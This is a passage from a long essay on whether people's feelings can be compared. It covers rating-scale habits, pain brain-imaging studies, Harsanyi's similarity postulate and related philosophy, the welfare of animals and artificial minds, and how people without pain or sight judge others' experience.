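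People who gave lower ratings were more likely to act, and the relationship was nearly linear in all three countries. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people can rate their feelings on a numerical scale even though no true scale exists, and say that nobody yet knows how.

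These results make it hard to dismiss ratings as noise. They are weaker evidence that ratings change in a straight line with feeling, because the straight line in the data is between ratings and actions. We would also have to assume that the chance of leaving changes in a straight line with feeling. If both ratings and the chance of leaving followed the logarithm of feeling, the data would look the same. Still, it would be quite a coincidence for both to curve in the same way across jobs, marriages and housing, unless the curves had a common cause.

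The results don't show how strongly one person feels compared with another either, because quitting is a choice, and Ben might quit at the same point even if he felt everything ten times as strongly. People's circumstances matter too, since someone with savings can afford to leave over milder unhappiness. Kaiser told Oxford Sparks that a next step would be to examine whether the relationship differs between men and women or between age groups.

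### Estimating each person's reporting habit

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to measure directly how each person uses a rating scale. They ask calibration questions, whose objective answer should be the same for everyone, so that differences in the answers come from how people use the scale. They describe each person's scale use with two numbers: the shifter, which is where the person centres the scale, and the stretcher, which is how widely the person's answers spread out.

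Suppose we show Ana and Ben two grey squares, with darkness 20 and 80 on a scale of 100. Ana rates them 20 and 80. Ben rates them 40 and 70, so his answers equal 30 plus half the darkness, and his *a* is 30. Both then rate their satisfaction with life at 70. Ana's corrected figure is still 70, but Ben's is (70 − 30) / 0.5 = 80. He was more satisfied than she was, but gave the same rating because he used the scale more cautiously.

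In a sample of about 3,350 people from the online labour market MTurk, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use that were correlated with demographic characteristics. If one group systematically gives higher ratings than another for the same level of well-being, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias. Benjamin and colleagues also separate habits that affect all of a person's answers from habits specific to one aspect of well-being, so their method doesn't have to assume that Ben rates his marriage the way he rates squares.

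The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, had two reviewers assess an interim version of the paper. Both praised the method highly, but one wanted more diverse and more reliable samples, according to The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. The researchers plan to revise the paper with data from another survey, the Understanding America Study.

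An unfeeling evaluator could run the whole procedure, since it only has to show people squares and do arithmetic. But the correction depends on people seeing the squares the same way. Similarly, a calibration question about well-being itself, such as how happy a person in a short description is, works only if everyone has the same level of happiness in mind. If Ben feels joy and misery half as strongly as other people do, he may still give the usual numbers for both the person described and himself, and the correction would not detect the difference. Calibration can identify unusual ways of using numbers, but using it to compare feelings requires the similarity assumption, that people alike in relevant respects feel alike.

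### Have the scales stretched over time?

The same problem arises when we compare one person's past and present. Richer people report being happier than poorer people, and people in richer countries report being happier than people in poorer ones, yet average reported life satisfaction in various countries has stayed flat while incomes rose. This is the Easterlin paradox. The usual explanation is that people's expectations rise with their incomes. Another is that people have become happier but also rate their happiness more strictly, so that a feeling they would once have rated an 8 now gets a 7.

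*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) compares how people rate their lives now with how they rate their past. If someone rated their life a 7 in 2010, but in 2015 rates their life in 2010 a 6, then a 7 on the old scale has become a 6 on the new one, if they remember correctly. After correcting American data for such changes, Prati and Senik found that well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, in line with national income, health and education. But people who believe that life generally improves may remember the past as worse than it was, and the method would count this error as a change of scale.

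*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't use memory. It checks whether the short-run effects of five major life events on reported happiness have shrunk over the years. If a point on the scale now covers twice as much feeling as it used to, an event that once lowered ratings by a full point should now lower them by half a point. This assumes that the event itself feels as bad as it did decades ago, but divorce may not feel as bad if it has become less shameful.

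*Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* applies similar reasoning to actions. If people have become happier but the scale has stretched, someone who says 4 today feels better than someone who said 4 in the past, and has less reason to leave a marriage or a job. Low ratings should therefore predict leaving less strongly than they used to. As its title suggests, the essay argues against the idea that the ratings hide a rise in happiness. The test assumes that leaving is as easy now as it was in the past.

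In the straight-line model, a life event changes a person's rating by *b* times the change in feeling, so *a* drops out. If Americans had started to mark everything one point lower, the life-events test would show no change, but the comparison with memories would detect the shift. Stable effects of life events would therefore be evidence against stretching, but they wouldn't rule out that people have become stricter.

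### Pain ratings and brain scans

Pain researchers can give everyone the same stimulus and record both their brain activity and their pain ratings. Coghill, McHaffie and Yen (2003), in *Neural correlates of interindividual differences in the subjective experience of pain*, did this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. According to Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center's *Brain Imaging Confirms that People Feel Pain Differently* (2003), a device heated a small patch of skin on the legs of 17 healthy volunteers to about 49°C. The least sensitive person rated the pain at around 1 out of 10 and the most sensitive at almost 9.

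People who rated their pain higher had more activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps people perceive where a stimulus is and how strong it is, and in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps process how unpleasant pain feels. Activity in the thalamus, which passes pain signals from the spinal cord to higher regions, differed little. Coghill concluded that the scans confirmed people's reports and that reports should guide treatment.

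Nineteen years later, Coghill worked on a much larger study that did not find the relationship. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) applied heat of 48°C to the legs of 101 people, whose pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10. No brain region's activity correlated with the differences in ratings between people. The Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern of brain activity that earlier researchers had developed to track changes in a person's pain, had a correlation of 0.002 with the ratings. A model that Hoeppli and colleagues trained on their own data had a correlation of 0.13, which could easily have been chance.

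Their scanner could distinguish 47°C from 48°C within the same people, and participants who rated a tone as louder had more activity in the auditory cortex, so a crude scanner alone doesn't explain the missing relationship. Hoeppli and colleagues still found no relationship when they selected participants to match the 2003 sample. They point out that the earlier study had only six highly sensitive and six less sensitive participants, so its result may have been due to chance.

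Later work suggests the relationship is real but modest. Gim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI*, reanalysed Hoeppli's scans and also found no relationship, but in a new sample of 124 people their model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.25. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six datasets from China, the United States and South Korea, totalling 1,046 people. They trained a model on 199 people's scans and tested it on 200 others, where its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.50. The model also worked for pressure and for other kinds of heat, though mostly less well.

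Their analysis of sample size helps to explain the conflicting results. A study would need about 280 people to detect half of the brain locations that correlated with ratings. When the model was trained on 70 or fewer people, its predictions were less accurate than using the average rating for everyone. A study could easily miss the relationship with 100 people or exaggerate it with 17.

Even the larger model explained just under a quarter of the variation between people in the test group. Adding questionnaires and other sensory tests raised this to 36%. The rest could come from noise in the scans, differences in pain that the scans miss, or differences in how people use the scale, and we can't tell from the correlations alone how much comes from each.

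Hoeppli and colleagues had other reasons for thinking that the ratings reflect real differences in pain. The more and less sensitive participants had similar scores for anxiety, depression and other traits that might affect how people answer. The less sensitive group also needed a larger temperature increase from 43°C before their ratings reliably went up.

*Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity* (Zhang, Geng and Hu, 2025) used scalp electrodes to study how well 633 people could tell pains of different intensities apart. The more a person's brain responses varied from moment to moment under stronger stimuli relative to weaker ones, the further apart that person tended to rate the two, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.43 in the three main datasets. The result held with a measure of discrimination that is less sensitive to how people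 use the rating scale, which removes some of the influence of reporting habits. This is evidence of a difference in perception, but telling two pains apart is different from feeling both of them strongly, so it leaves open whether people who do it well suffer more from either pain.

### Could a scan replace the report?

In a 2003 study, brain scans matched participants' pain ratings, and Coghill took this as confirmation of the ratings. In a 2022 study, the scans did not match the ratings, and Hoeppli and colleagues concluded that fMRI might not be a useful measure of pain. They endorsed the old clinical rule that "pain is what the patient says it is". They had some independent grounds for trusting the ratings, but both studies used the ratings as the standard for judging the scans.

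A measure that researchers develop from people's reports can still be more accurate than the reports. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same pain and the same brain response, but she rates it 4 and he rates it 6. A model trained on brain scans and ratings from many such people will predict about 5 for both. If people's reporting habits are unrelated to what the scanner detects, the model averages them out, and its predictions show how Ana's pain compares with Ben's better than their own ratings do. If the habits are related to it, the model learns them along with the pain. For example, people who give high ratings might also pay more attention to the painful heat used in the experiment. The same problem would arise with a language model trained to predict people's ratings from text.

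A scan would be most useful for patients who can't speak, but the evaluator has no ratings from them to compare it with. The evaluator would have to assume that the same brain activity goes with the same amount of pain in these patients as in the people whose ratings trained the model. That assumption could fail even among people who can speak. If each unit of brain activity caused Ben twice as much pain as it caused Ana, but he raised his rating half as much for each unit of pain, his scans and ratings would both match hers even though he suffered twice as much.

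## Assuming that similar minds feel alike

If Ben's ratings and brain scans match Ana's, most people would conclude that they are in about the same amount of pain. Harsanyi defended this kind of inference. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, begins with an example in which he has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to whichever friend would enjoy it most.

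His friends have different tastes, so the same ticket would give them different amounts of pleasure. As with extended preferences, Harsanyi includes the causes of these differences in the description of each person. If *R*ᵢ lists the relevant traits of person *i*, and *A*ᵢ lists *i*'s circumstances, then

welfare of *i* = *V*(*A*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)

*V* stands for the psychological laws that turn circumstances and traits into welfare, and it has no subscript because these laws are the same for everyone. Whatever makes Ben respond differently from Ana is included in his *R*, and if their circumstances and traits were the same, their welfare would be too. In 1977 Harsanyi named this premise the similarity postulate. Under it, after allowing for known differences in taste, upbringing and so on, we may assume that other people's basic reactions are much like our own.

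Broome's objection to Harsanyi's extended preferences doesn't apply here, at least if welfare is a matter of feeling. Olga and Neil can disagree about whose life they would rather have and still agree about how much pleasure and pain each life would contain.

Harsanyi admits we know very little about *V*. He expects people to make significant mistakes, especially about those from very different backgrounds, but points out that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless.

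The postulate also has to supply only a few comparisons. Suppose we have an interval scale for each person, and we judge that Ana at home is as well off as Ben at work, and that Ana by the sea is as well off as Ben on his boat. If Ana's two states are 0 and 1 on her scale, and Ben's are 2 and 7 on his, then one of her units equals five of his, and every other comparison between them follows. Harsanyi uses this reasoning to show that anyone who accepts interval scales for individuals and comparisons of how well off people are must also accept comparisons of how much they gain.

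### What we have to add to the evidence

In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, the philosopher List (2002) explained more exactly how an observer gets from evidence to a comparison. His defence of such comparisons has four premises.

1. Nobody can observe another person's welfare directly. We construct a theory that gives each person a welfare scale and describes how welfare affects behaviour, and we keep the theory only if it fits what we observe.
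2. Given such a theory, comparisons between people follow by logic, provided the theory fixes the scales tightly enough.
3. Choices don't fix them tightly enough, but there are other signs of welfare, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and neural activity. We can measure these on one scale for everybody.
4. Welfare produces these signs in the same way in everybody.

To see how the fourth premise works, suppose Ana grimaces as much at losing 0.4 of her units as Ben does at losing 0.2 of his. If equal grimaces mean equal losses, Ben's unit is worth two of Ana's. In the earlier choice between X, Y and Z, option Z had the highest total whenever Ben's unit was worth between 5/9 and 5 of Ana's, so the evaluator should choose Z. This method works as long as larger losses produce larger grimaces and the relationship is the same for both people, even if grimaces don't grow in proportion to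 losses.

Grimaces at losses are a sign of changes in welfare, so they would let us compare those changes between people. A sign of how well off someone is at a given moment would let us compare levels of welfare, and a sign that showed only whether someone was above or below zero would still let us tell good lives from bad ones. List shows that any one of these three kinds of comparison is enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem, the result that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one meets four modest conditions.

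We assume the fourth premise rather than observe it. List compares it to a rule of translation, using an example from W. V. Quine. A speaker of an unfamiliar language says "Gavagai!" whenever we would say "Rabbit!". The word may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean "undetached rabbit part", and nothing the speaker does will rule that out if we adjust the rest of the translation to fit. People translate anyway, because they have conventions and prefer the simpler scheme. List thinks they can compare welfare in the same way, even if there turns out to be no fact about which scheme is correct.

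That establishes that comparisons are possible, but someone deciding whose pain to treat also wants them to be true. List describes some people who believe the fourth premise, perhaps because they think feelings are reducible to brain states, and others who adopt it only as good scientific method. An evaluator in the second group could consistently apply a rule for comparing Ana with Ben, but it would have no reason to think the results matched what Ana and Ben feel.

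### A hidden multiplier

William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of modern economics, thought that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another and nobody could discover it. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind", he wrote, as quoted by List. Lionel Robbins, as we saw earlier, rejected such comparisons, on the grounds that introspection doesn't allow one person to measure what is going on in another's mind.

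Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, separates Robbins's worry from Jevons's. Robbins's is that comparing welfare would require getting into other people's minds, which is impossible. But that need not stop us from knowing about them, just as we know how hot the sun is without getting inside it. Jevons's worry is harder to answer, because even if we had all the evidence there could be, more than one set of welfare numbers would fit it.

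The difference he describes stays hidden only if, as he says, the greater sensitivity is "in a like ratio in all directions". If Ben felt pain a thousand times as strongly as Ana but pleasure only as strongly as she does, he would give up far more pleasure than she would to avoid a headache, and we could see it in his choices. The multiplier must apply to everything he feels, and something must exactly cancel its effect on his face, voice and ratings.

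In 1955 Harsanyi called a hidden difference of this sort "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". He thought that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect, sound scientific method requires us to assume that they feel alike. Scientists do reject gratuitous hypotheses, and Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that mental states are real but unobservable, on a par with electrons. But a physicist who supposed that some electrons had twice the usual charge would predict different measurements. If we suppose that Ben feels twice Ana's pain but expresses it at half the rate, we predict exactly the same behaviour as before, so only simplicity counts against the idea. Donald Davidson's sceptic answers that if the evidence doesn't favour a difference, it doesn't favour sameness either, and science gives us no reason to assume either one.

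Simplicity also doesn't always favor one answer. Suppose Ben always grimaces half as much as Ana in response to the same events. He may feel half as much as she does and express it normally, or feel as much and be less expressive. Both explanations add one difference between Ben and Ana, so they are equally simple. We can't choose between them by assuming that similar people feel alike unless we know which similarities matter.

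The multiplier has to be fairly large to affect most decisions. If Ben expresses half as much of his losses as Ana does, his unit is worth four of hers instead of two, and the evaluator should still choose Z. The evaluator would choose wrongly only if Ben expressed less than 40% as much as Ana does, or more than 3.6 times as much.

### Doing without one's own case

Sevilla (2009) holds in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* that comparing welfare raises the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know about anyone else's mental states. A traditional solution, which John Stuart Mill gave in the nineteenth century, is an argument from analogy. When I burn my hand, I feel pain and then cry out. Other people have bodies like mine and cry out when they burn their hands, so they probably feel pain before they cry out.

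The unfeeling evaluator can't use this argument. It can talk fluently about pain while feeling nothing, so if it reasoned by analogy from its own case, it would wrongly conclude that nobody else feels anything either. It can resist that conclusion because it knows that it learned to describe pain from people, and people can't all have learned it from somebody else.

How much it has lost is less clear. Critics of Mill have long objected that he generalises from a single case, and a single case is especially poor evidence about how strong feelings are. Ana's own toothache can't show her how much the strength of toothache varies between people, just as one person's height can't show how much heights vary. When she assumes that Ben's toothache is about as bad as hers, she is already relying on the similarity postulate.

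Philosophers of mind disagree about whether people ordinarily argue like this. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, contrasts two accounts. On the "theory" account, people work out what others feel from general principles about the causes and effects of feelings. On the "simulation" account, they pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires and see what happens in their own minds. According to *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), Alvin Goldman claimed in 1995 that ordinary people compare welfare by simulation and that this method is reliable.

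Simulation would explain why comparisons seem so easy. To decide which friend should get the Mozart ticket, I imagine being each of them at the concert. Both imagined pleasures occur in my mind, so they share a unit, and I only have to notice which is greater. But that unit is my own, so if one friend feels everything twice as strongly as I do, my imitation of her pleasure will be only half as strong as the real one. Simulation therefore also depends on the similarity postulate, though the person doing it may never notice the assumption.

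An evaluator without feelings can't simulate them, but it can use a theory, such as Harsanyi's *V*. It might do better than Harsanyi in one respect. He imagines people who claim to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that leaves him cold despite his best efforts, and he thinks there may be no way for him to decide whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. The evaluator has no response of its own to any art, so enjoyment of this art is no more foreign to it than enjoyment of Mozart. In both cases it would examine what people give up to see or hear the work, how they act when nobody is watching, and what happens in their brains.

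Mauro Rossi, developing an idea of Davidson's, gives a different reason for accepting similarity. As Gandjour reports it, we make sense of other people's behaviour by believing that they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances, so interpretation depends on this belief. This seems to show at most that interpreters need the belief, which could still be false. The argument would also be weaker if the evaluator could predict people well without assuming that they were like itself, since an interpreter would then need to believe only that people are like one another.

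### From like structure to like strength

Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and it requires no example from one's own life. The evaluator could use it to argue that people have feelings, since having feelings would explain why people began to talk about them. It is less obvious that the evaluator could use it to learn how strong those feelings are.

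The argument for this assumption could start with changes within individuals. Suppose a drug reduces the activity of certain brain cells, and patients say that their pain has eased, with larger doses easing it more. Each patient is compared only with themselves, so steady differences in how people report pain largely cancel out. If the pattern recurs in thousands of patients, the best explanation is presumably a law of nature connecting the activity of those cells with the strength of pain. Such a law would apply to everyone, so two people with exactly the same brain in exactly the same state should feel the same amount of pain. A thousandfold difference between them would have to come from something other than their brains. Someone could believe in such a difference, but even many dualists, who deny that feelings are physical, think that the same brain states produce the same feelings in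 everyone.

Nothing in this argument depends on the evaluator having felt pain. But it covers only identical brains, and real people's brains differ. Suppose the law is

strength of pain = density × activity

where "density" is the density of some kind of connection between brain cells, which varies from person to person but stays the same throughout adult life. Ana's density is 1 and Ben's is 2. Halving the activity halves the pain in both of them, so their reports before and after taking the drug could be the same. A simpler law that left out density would fit those reports equally well, and would wrongly imply that Ben's pain is no worse than Ana's.

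Ana couldn't do better by consulting her own pain, because she has only felt pain at a density of 1 and can't compare it with pain at a density of 2.

The evaluator could learn whether density affects the strength of pain if one person's density changed. If an illness doubled Ana's density, and she remembered accurately how a burn used to feel, she would say that the same burn now hurt twice as much. Enough cases like hers would show that density belongs in the law, and the evaluator could then apply it to Ben. It could infer similar strength from similar structure in this way, but only for the kinds of difference between people that sometimes also arise within one person, and only as far as people's memories are reliable.

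Perhaps evolution has kept such features roughly equal. *Intraspecific economics* argues that evolutionary theory, combined with work on how genes, culture and technology evolve together, supports the idea that comparisons between people are sometimes possible. Common descent gives us a reason to expect that people's feelings depend on similar mechanisms. But natural selection works on what animals do, so a multiplier that strengthened all of an animal's feelings equally without changing its behaviour would not affect its survival. Selection could keep the multiplier steady only if the mechanism behind it affected survival in some other way.

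### Brains that differ a little

St. Jules thinks that comparisons are fairly precise between similar brains and become vaguer as the brains become less alike. In his simplest case, two brains are identical, or at least work identically. We can find the state of one brain that corresponds to a given state of the other and compare the two states as if they belonged to one individual.

In his next case, brains B1 and B2 receive the same painful signals, and differ only in that some of the neurons that contribute to unpleasantness are less sensitive in B2, or missing. He thinks it likely that B1's experience, E1, is at least as unpleasant as B2's experience, E2. We can also look for a milder experience of B1's, E1′, that is no worse than E2. Then

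unpleasantness of E1 ≥ unpleasantness of E2 ≥ unpleasantness of E1′

Both outer terms belong to B1, so we can measure the difference between them on B1's own scale. Perhaps E2 is less unpleasant than E1 by between 0 and 0.01. St. Jules adds that there may be no fact about the exact difference, in which case there would be nothing to know about it beyond those two limits.

It seems that an evaluator could make this comparison without having felt anything unpleasant itself. It has to know which neurons contribute to unpleasantness, which it can learn from people who can describe their pain. It also has to assume that losing a few neurons doesn't make each of the others contribute more. That assumption could be false, but a surgeon might find out by asking a patient about their pain before and after an operation.

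St. Jules compares very different brains by imagining one changed into the other in many small steps and adding up the limits for each step. In his figures, the combined limits widen quickly.

| Change in unpleasantness at this step | Total change so far |
|---|---|
| +1 to +4 | +1 to +4 |
| −3 to −1 | −2 to +3 |
| +1 to +4 | −1 to +7 |
| −3 to −1 | −4 to +6 |
| +2 to +3 | −2 to +9 |

After two steps we can no longer say which experience is worse. But the limits don't have to widen with every step. If a step undoes the one before it, we are back at the original brain and the total change is zero. If two routes lead from one brain to another, and the limits on both are correct, the answer must lie where the two sets of limits overlap.

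A similar calculation shows how many steps the evaluator could take before it could no longer tell which of X, Y and Z is best. Suppose it changes a copy of Ana into Ben step by step, and each step might raise or lower the value of the unit by up to 10%. If this takes five steps, Ben's unit is worth at least 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 of Ana's, which is still above 5/9, so Z is the right choice. If it takes six, the lower limit is about 0.53, and X might be better.

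This picture fits the difficulty with density rather well, since the evaluator can compare people to the extent that small changes in one brain show what the differences between brains do. But it assumes that very small physical changes make only small differences to how strong feelings are. We have some evidence for that in people, but none about the long series of brains between a person and a hen, most of which have never existed and many of which couldn't answer questions.

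### Counting noticeable differences

An older proposal, made by the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, would avoid the vagueness by treating the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as a unit of the same size for everyone. If Ana can distinguish 40 steps between her worst and best states and Ben can distinguish 20, her range of welfare is twice his by this measure. An unfeeling evaluator could use this method because it would only have to find out which states people can tell apart.

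Yew-Kwang Ng gave an ethical argument for the same unit in 1975. Its principle, for two people, is that we should make a change if one prefers it and the other can't tell the difference. Suppose a change raises Ana's welfare by one noticeable step and lowers Ben's by 0.9 of a step. Ben doesn't notice, so we should make the change. But if Ben's step were worth 1.5 of Ana's, his loss would equal 1.35 of her steps, and the change would lower the total. So if we want the highest total, his step can't be worth that much. Repeating the argument with losses closer to a full step shows that his step can't be worth any more than hers, and swapping Ana and Ben shows that hers can't be worth more than his.

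The principle is open to doubt, because people may care about losses too small to notice, and a series of such losses can add up to a large one. More importantly for the evaluator, the argument is about how we should treat people, and it gives no reason to think that the smallest step Ana can notice feels as large to her as Ben's does to him.

Some evidence suggests that just-noticeable steps differ in size even within one person. Stevens found that such steps in loudness sound larger for loud tones than for quiet ones. Training also lets a wine taster distinguish far more wines than a novice can, but it would be odd to infer that she enjoys her dinner many times as much.

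Counting the steps would also fail to reveal Jevons's hidden multiplier. People fail to notice small changes partly because their feelings fluctuate at random, so the number of steps depends on the range of feeling divided by the size of the fluctuations. If Ana's feelings run from 0 to 100 and fluctuate by about 5, she has about 20 steps. If Ben's run from 0 to 1,000 and fluctuate by about 50, he also has about 20. Counting steps would give them equal ranges of welfare even though he feels everything ten times as strongly.

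Counting distinguishable levels could give absurd results for artificial minds. An engineer could let a machine distinguish a million levels of damage by storing the level to six digits. If the machine had any feelings at all, adding three more digits would make its welfare range a thousand times larger by this count.

### Other species and artificial minds

Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, ask how far welfare comparisons could extend beyond humans. They begin with a doctor who must choose between treating a man with a severed artery and a man with a papercut. Other things equal, the doctor should treat the man with the severed artery, because he has more at stake. If we replace that man with a dog who has a severed artery, they think the dog should plausibly still come first, although we may be less certain. They then replace the dog with Fob, a virtual human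 in a future computer, who has a virtual severed artery "with everything that entails".

A dog can't rate its pain, so the evaluator would need some observable stand-in for the strength of its feelings. Fischer and Sebo mention how much information a being can process as one possibility, without endorsing it. They explain that any such stand-in depends on assuming that welfare in different beings has broadly similar structures, functions and origins. This is the similarity postulate again, applied to beings that are much less alike. Dogs and people share ancestors and have many of the same brain structures. An artificial mind would have a different origin and might also have a different structure and function, so the same amount of processing might come with far more feeling, far less, or none.

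The dog's brain has the same kinds of cells as ours but works somewhat differently, while Fob's mind might do everything a human mind does, but on silicon chips. If feelings depend only on how a mind works, as functionalists believe, then Fob counts as one of St. Jules's identical brains, and we can compare him with a human patient more exactly than we can compare the dog. If feelings depend on living cells, Fob may feel nothing. So the evaluator would consider a range of amounts that the dog might feel, but it would mainly be unsure whether Fob feels as much as a human or nothing at all.

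Fischer and Sebo also consider the possibility that feelings in carbon and in silicon are of different types, and that comparing their strength makes no sense. Christine Korsgaard similarly holds that we can judge an animal's life only by the standards of its own kind. On that view, the evaluator would have no common scale for comparing an elephant's welfare with an ant's, whatever evidence it had.

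Fischer and Sebo are still cautiously optimistic. One reason is that researchers have developed methods for comparing welfare between people and between species that are good enough for some purposes, even though some experts had thought each comparison impossible. That record seems a fairly weak guide to artificial minds. Each extension has relied on features that the new group shared with the old one, and there are fewer of these every time. The methods for animals have also had little independent testing, because animals can't confirm what researchers infer about their feelings.

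Fischer and Sebo are also optimistic because artificial minds might be able to tell people what they feel. They agree that scepticism about such testimony is reasonable at present, but think people may eventually have some reason to trust it. Honesty would not be enough, since Fob might sincerely use the word "agony" for a different strength of feeling. If a system had learned to talk about feelings from human writing, there would be a further reason to doubt its testimony, because the unfeeling evaluator could have learned in the same way.

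Fischer and Sebo also point out that welfare may not consist in feelings at all, in which case we may be able to observe some of what determines it in a machine. Many decisions need only rough comparisons. If we can save only one of an elephant and an ant from a burning house, it may be enough to think that the elephant is somewhat likely to suffer somewhat more. The evaluator could make that judgement about as well as anyone.

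In a harder version, a firefighter must choose between saving a biological ant in a physical house and a virtual human in a virtual one. Fischer and Sebo ask whether the firefighter should flip a coin or go by cognitive complexity and length of life. Complexity may be some guide to how much the virtual human would suffer if it could suffer. But it is poor evidence that the virtual human can suffer, because the unfeeling evaluator also has a complex mind and would not suffer in a fire.

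## People and machines judging feelings they have never had

Philosophical arguments may show that an evaluator without feelings could in principle compare people's welfare, but how accurately it would do so is partly an empirical question. People who have never felt physical pain, or who have never seen a colour, are in a similar position. So are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions about feelings after learning from enormous amounts of text.

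### People who can't feel pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare inherited condition in which the nerve fibres that carry pain signals don't work properly. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) compared how people with this condition and a control group judge other people's pain. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), none of the twelve patients winced or pulled away from pinpricks, hard pressure or heat of 50°C.

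The participants read descriptions of events, such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated how painful each would be from 1 to 10. They also judged pain from people's faces. Finally, they watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar, and rated the injured person's pain from 1 to 10. The clips had no visible or audible signs of pain.

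| What participants judged | What they had to go on | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Written events | Words | Similar ratings |
| Faces | The person's expression | Very similar readiness to see pain |
| Clips of accidents | The accident alone | Lower and more variable ratings |

The patients had presumably heard people talk about dentists and mosquitoes, so they could know that drilling is much worse than a bite without having felt either. A grimace also shows how someone is reacting. In the clips they had only the fall to judge from, and people rarely explain how much it hurts to fall off a horizontal bar.

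Danziger and colleagues concluded that people who have never felt pain might greatly underestimate it in others when emotional cues are missing. That seems plausible, but the study compared the patients' judgments with those of the controls, not with what the gymnast would have said. The controls may also have misjudged the gymnast's pain, because visible damage is a poor guide to pain. According to Scientific American's *MIND on Pain*, the damage on an osteoarthritis patient's x-ray often has little relation to the patient's discomfort.

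Everyone also filled in a questionnaire about emotional empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings, and the two groups had similar scores. Patients with more empathy saw more pain in the faces and the clips, but empathy made no clear difference among the controls. Empathy may therefore have partly made up for the patients' missing experience. One or two unusual people can produce a correlation in a group of twelve, but a later brain-imaging study also found that empathy played a special part in the patients.

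Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron published that study in 2009. They scanned 13 patients and 13 controls who were watching videos of injuries and of faces in pain, according to *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009). Two regions that researchers associate with pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Danziger told Science News that his team had expected a huge difference (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*).

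The groups did differ in regions near the middle of the brain that help people take someone else's perspective. Patients with high empathy scores had high activity there, while in the controls this activity was only weakly related to empathy. Danziger said the patients' empathy was "far from automatic."

The brain's "pain regions" can be active without any pain, so the activity in the patients' scans doesn't show that they felt a faint copy of the pain they were watching. Tim Salomons and colleagues applied a painful stimulus to the right hands of two people who can't feel pain and four who can. Radiology Business' *The ‘pain matrix’ may only be peripherally related to pain* reports that the four controls rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average and the other two felt none, but the scans showed no significant difference between the groups in the regions that pain usually activates.

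Danziger's team thinks the activity in the 2009 study reflected how upsetting the scenes were. The same regions respond to grief and social exclusion, which people with this condition can feel as well as anyone, so the patients may have used emotional pain to understand physical pain. *Pain suffering and the self* points out that they also feel distress when they see pictures of injuries. In this respect they resemble Martha, who has never seen cherry red but has seen the reds on either side of it. The unfeeling evaluator has no grief, distress or emotional empathy to draw on, so it might do worse than any of the patients unless it had another source of information.

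People who can feel pain seem to use that ability when they judge other people's pain. Rütgen and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation suggest that empathy for pain is grounded in self pain*, found that a placebo painkiller lowered people's empathy for the pain of others. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes a similar effect of hypnosis. That paper also suggests that people born without pain may rely more on reasoning about other people's perspectives, or that their brains may have developed differently. The placebo and hypnosis experiments are evidence about how people usually judge pain, but they don't rule out judging it in other ways, without ever having felt it.

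### Colour without sight

John Locke thought that nobody could learn from words what a colour is. *Aligning sensations* retells his 1690 story about a studious blind man who boasted that he finally understood scarlet, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Blind people may not be able to learn from words what scarlet looks like, but they can learn how it relates to other colours, and psychologists have tested how well they do.

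Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, studied 16 students who had been blind since birth or early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at about age 15 on average, and 16 who could see. Each student ranked all 36 pairs of nine colour names by how similar the colours were. A computer program then placed the names on a flat map, with similar colours close together.

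For sighted people, the map of colours is a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. The map for the early-blind students was the same circle, except that gold was swapped with yellow, and purple with violet. Ten of these students said they hadn't thought of a rainbow or a colour wheel. They had mostly learned about colours from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and about what to wear.

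The early-blind students agreed with each other less than the sighted students did. Their group's map explained 44% of the variation in their rankings, compared with 79% for the sighted group. It explained 83% of the variation for one early-blind student, close to the best figure for a sighted student (87%), but only 8% for another. Sight doesn't seem to be necessary for learning how colours relate, but people without it depend more on what they happen to have heard.

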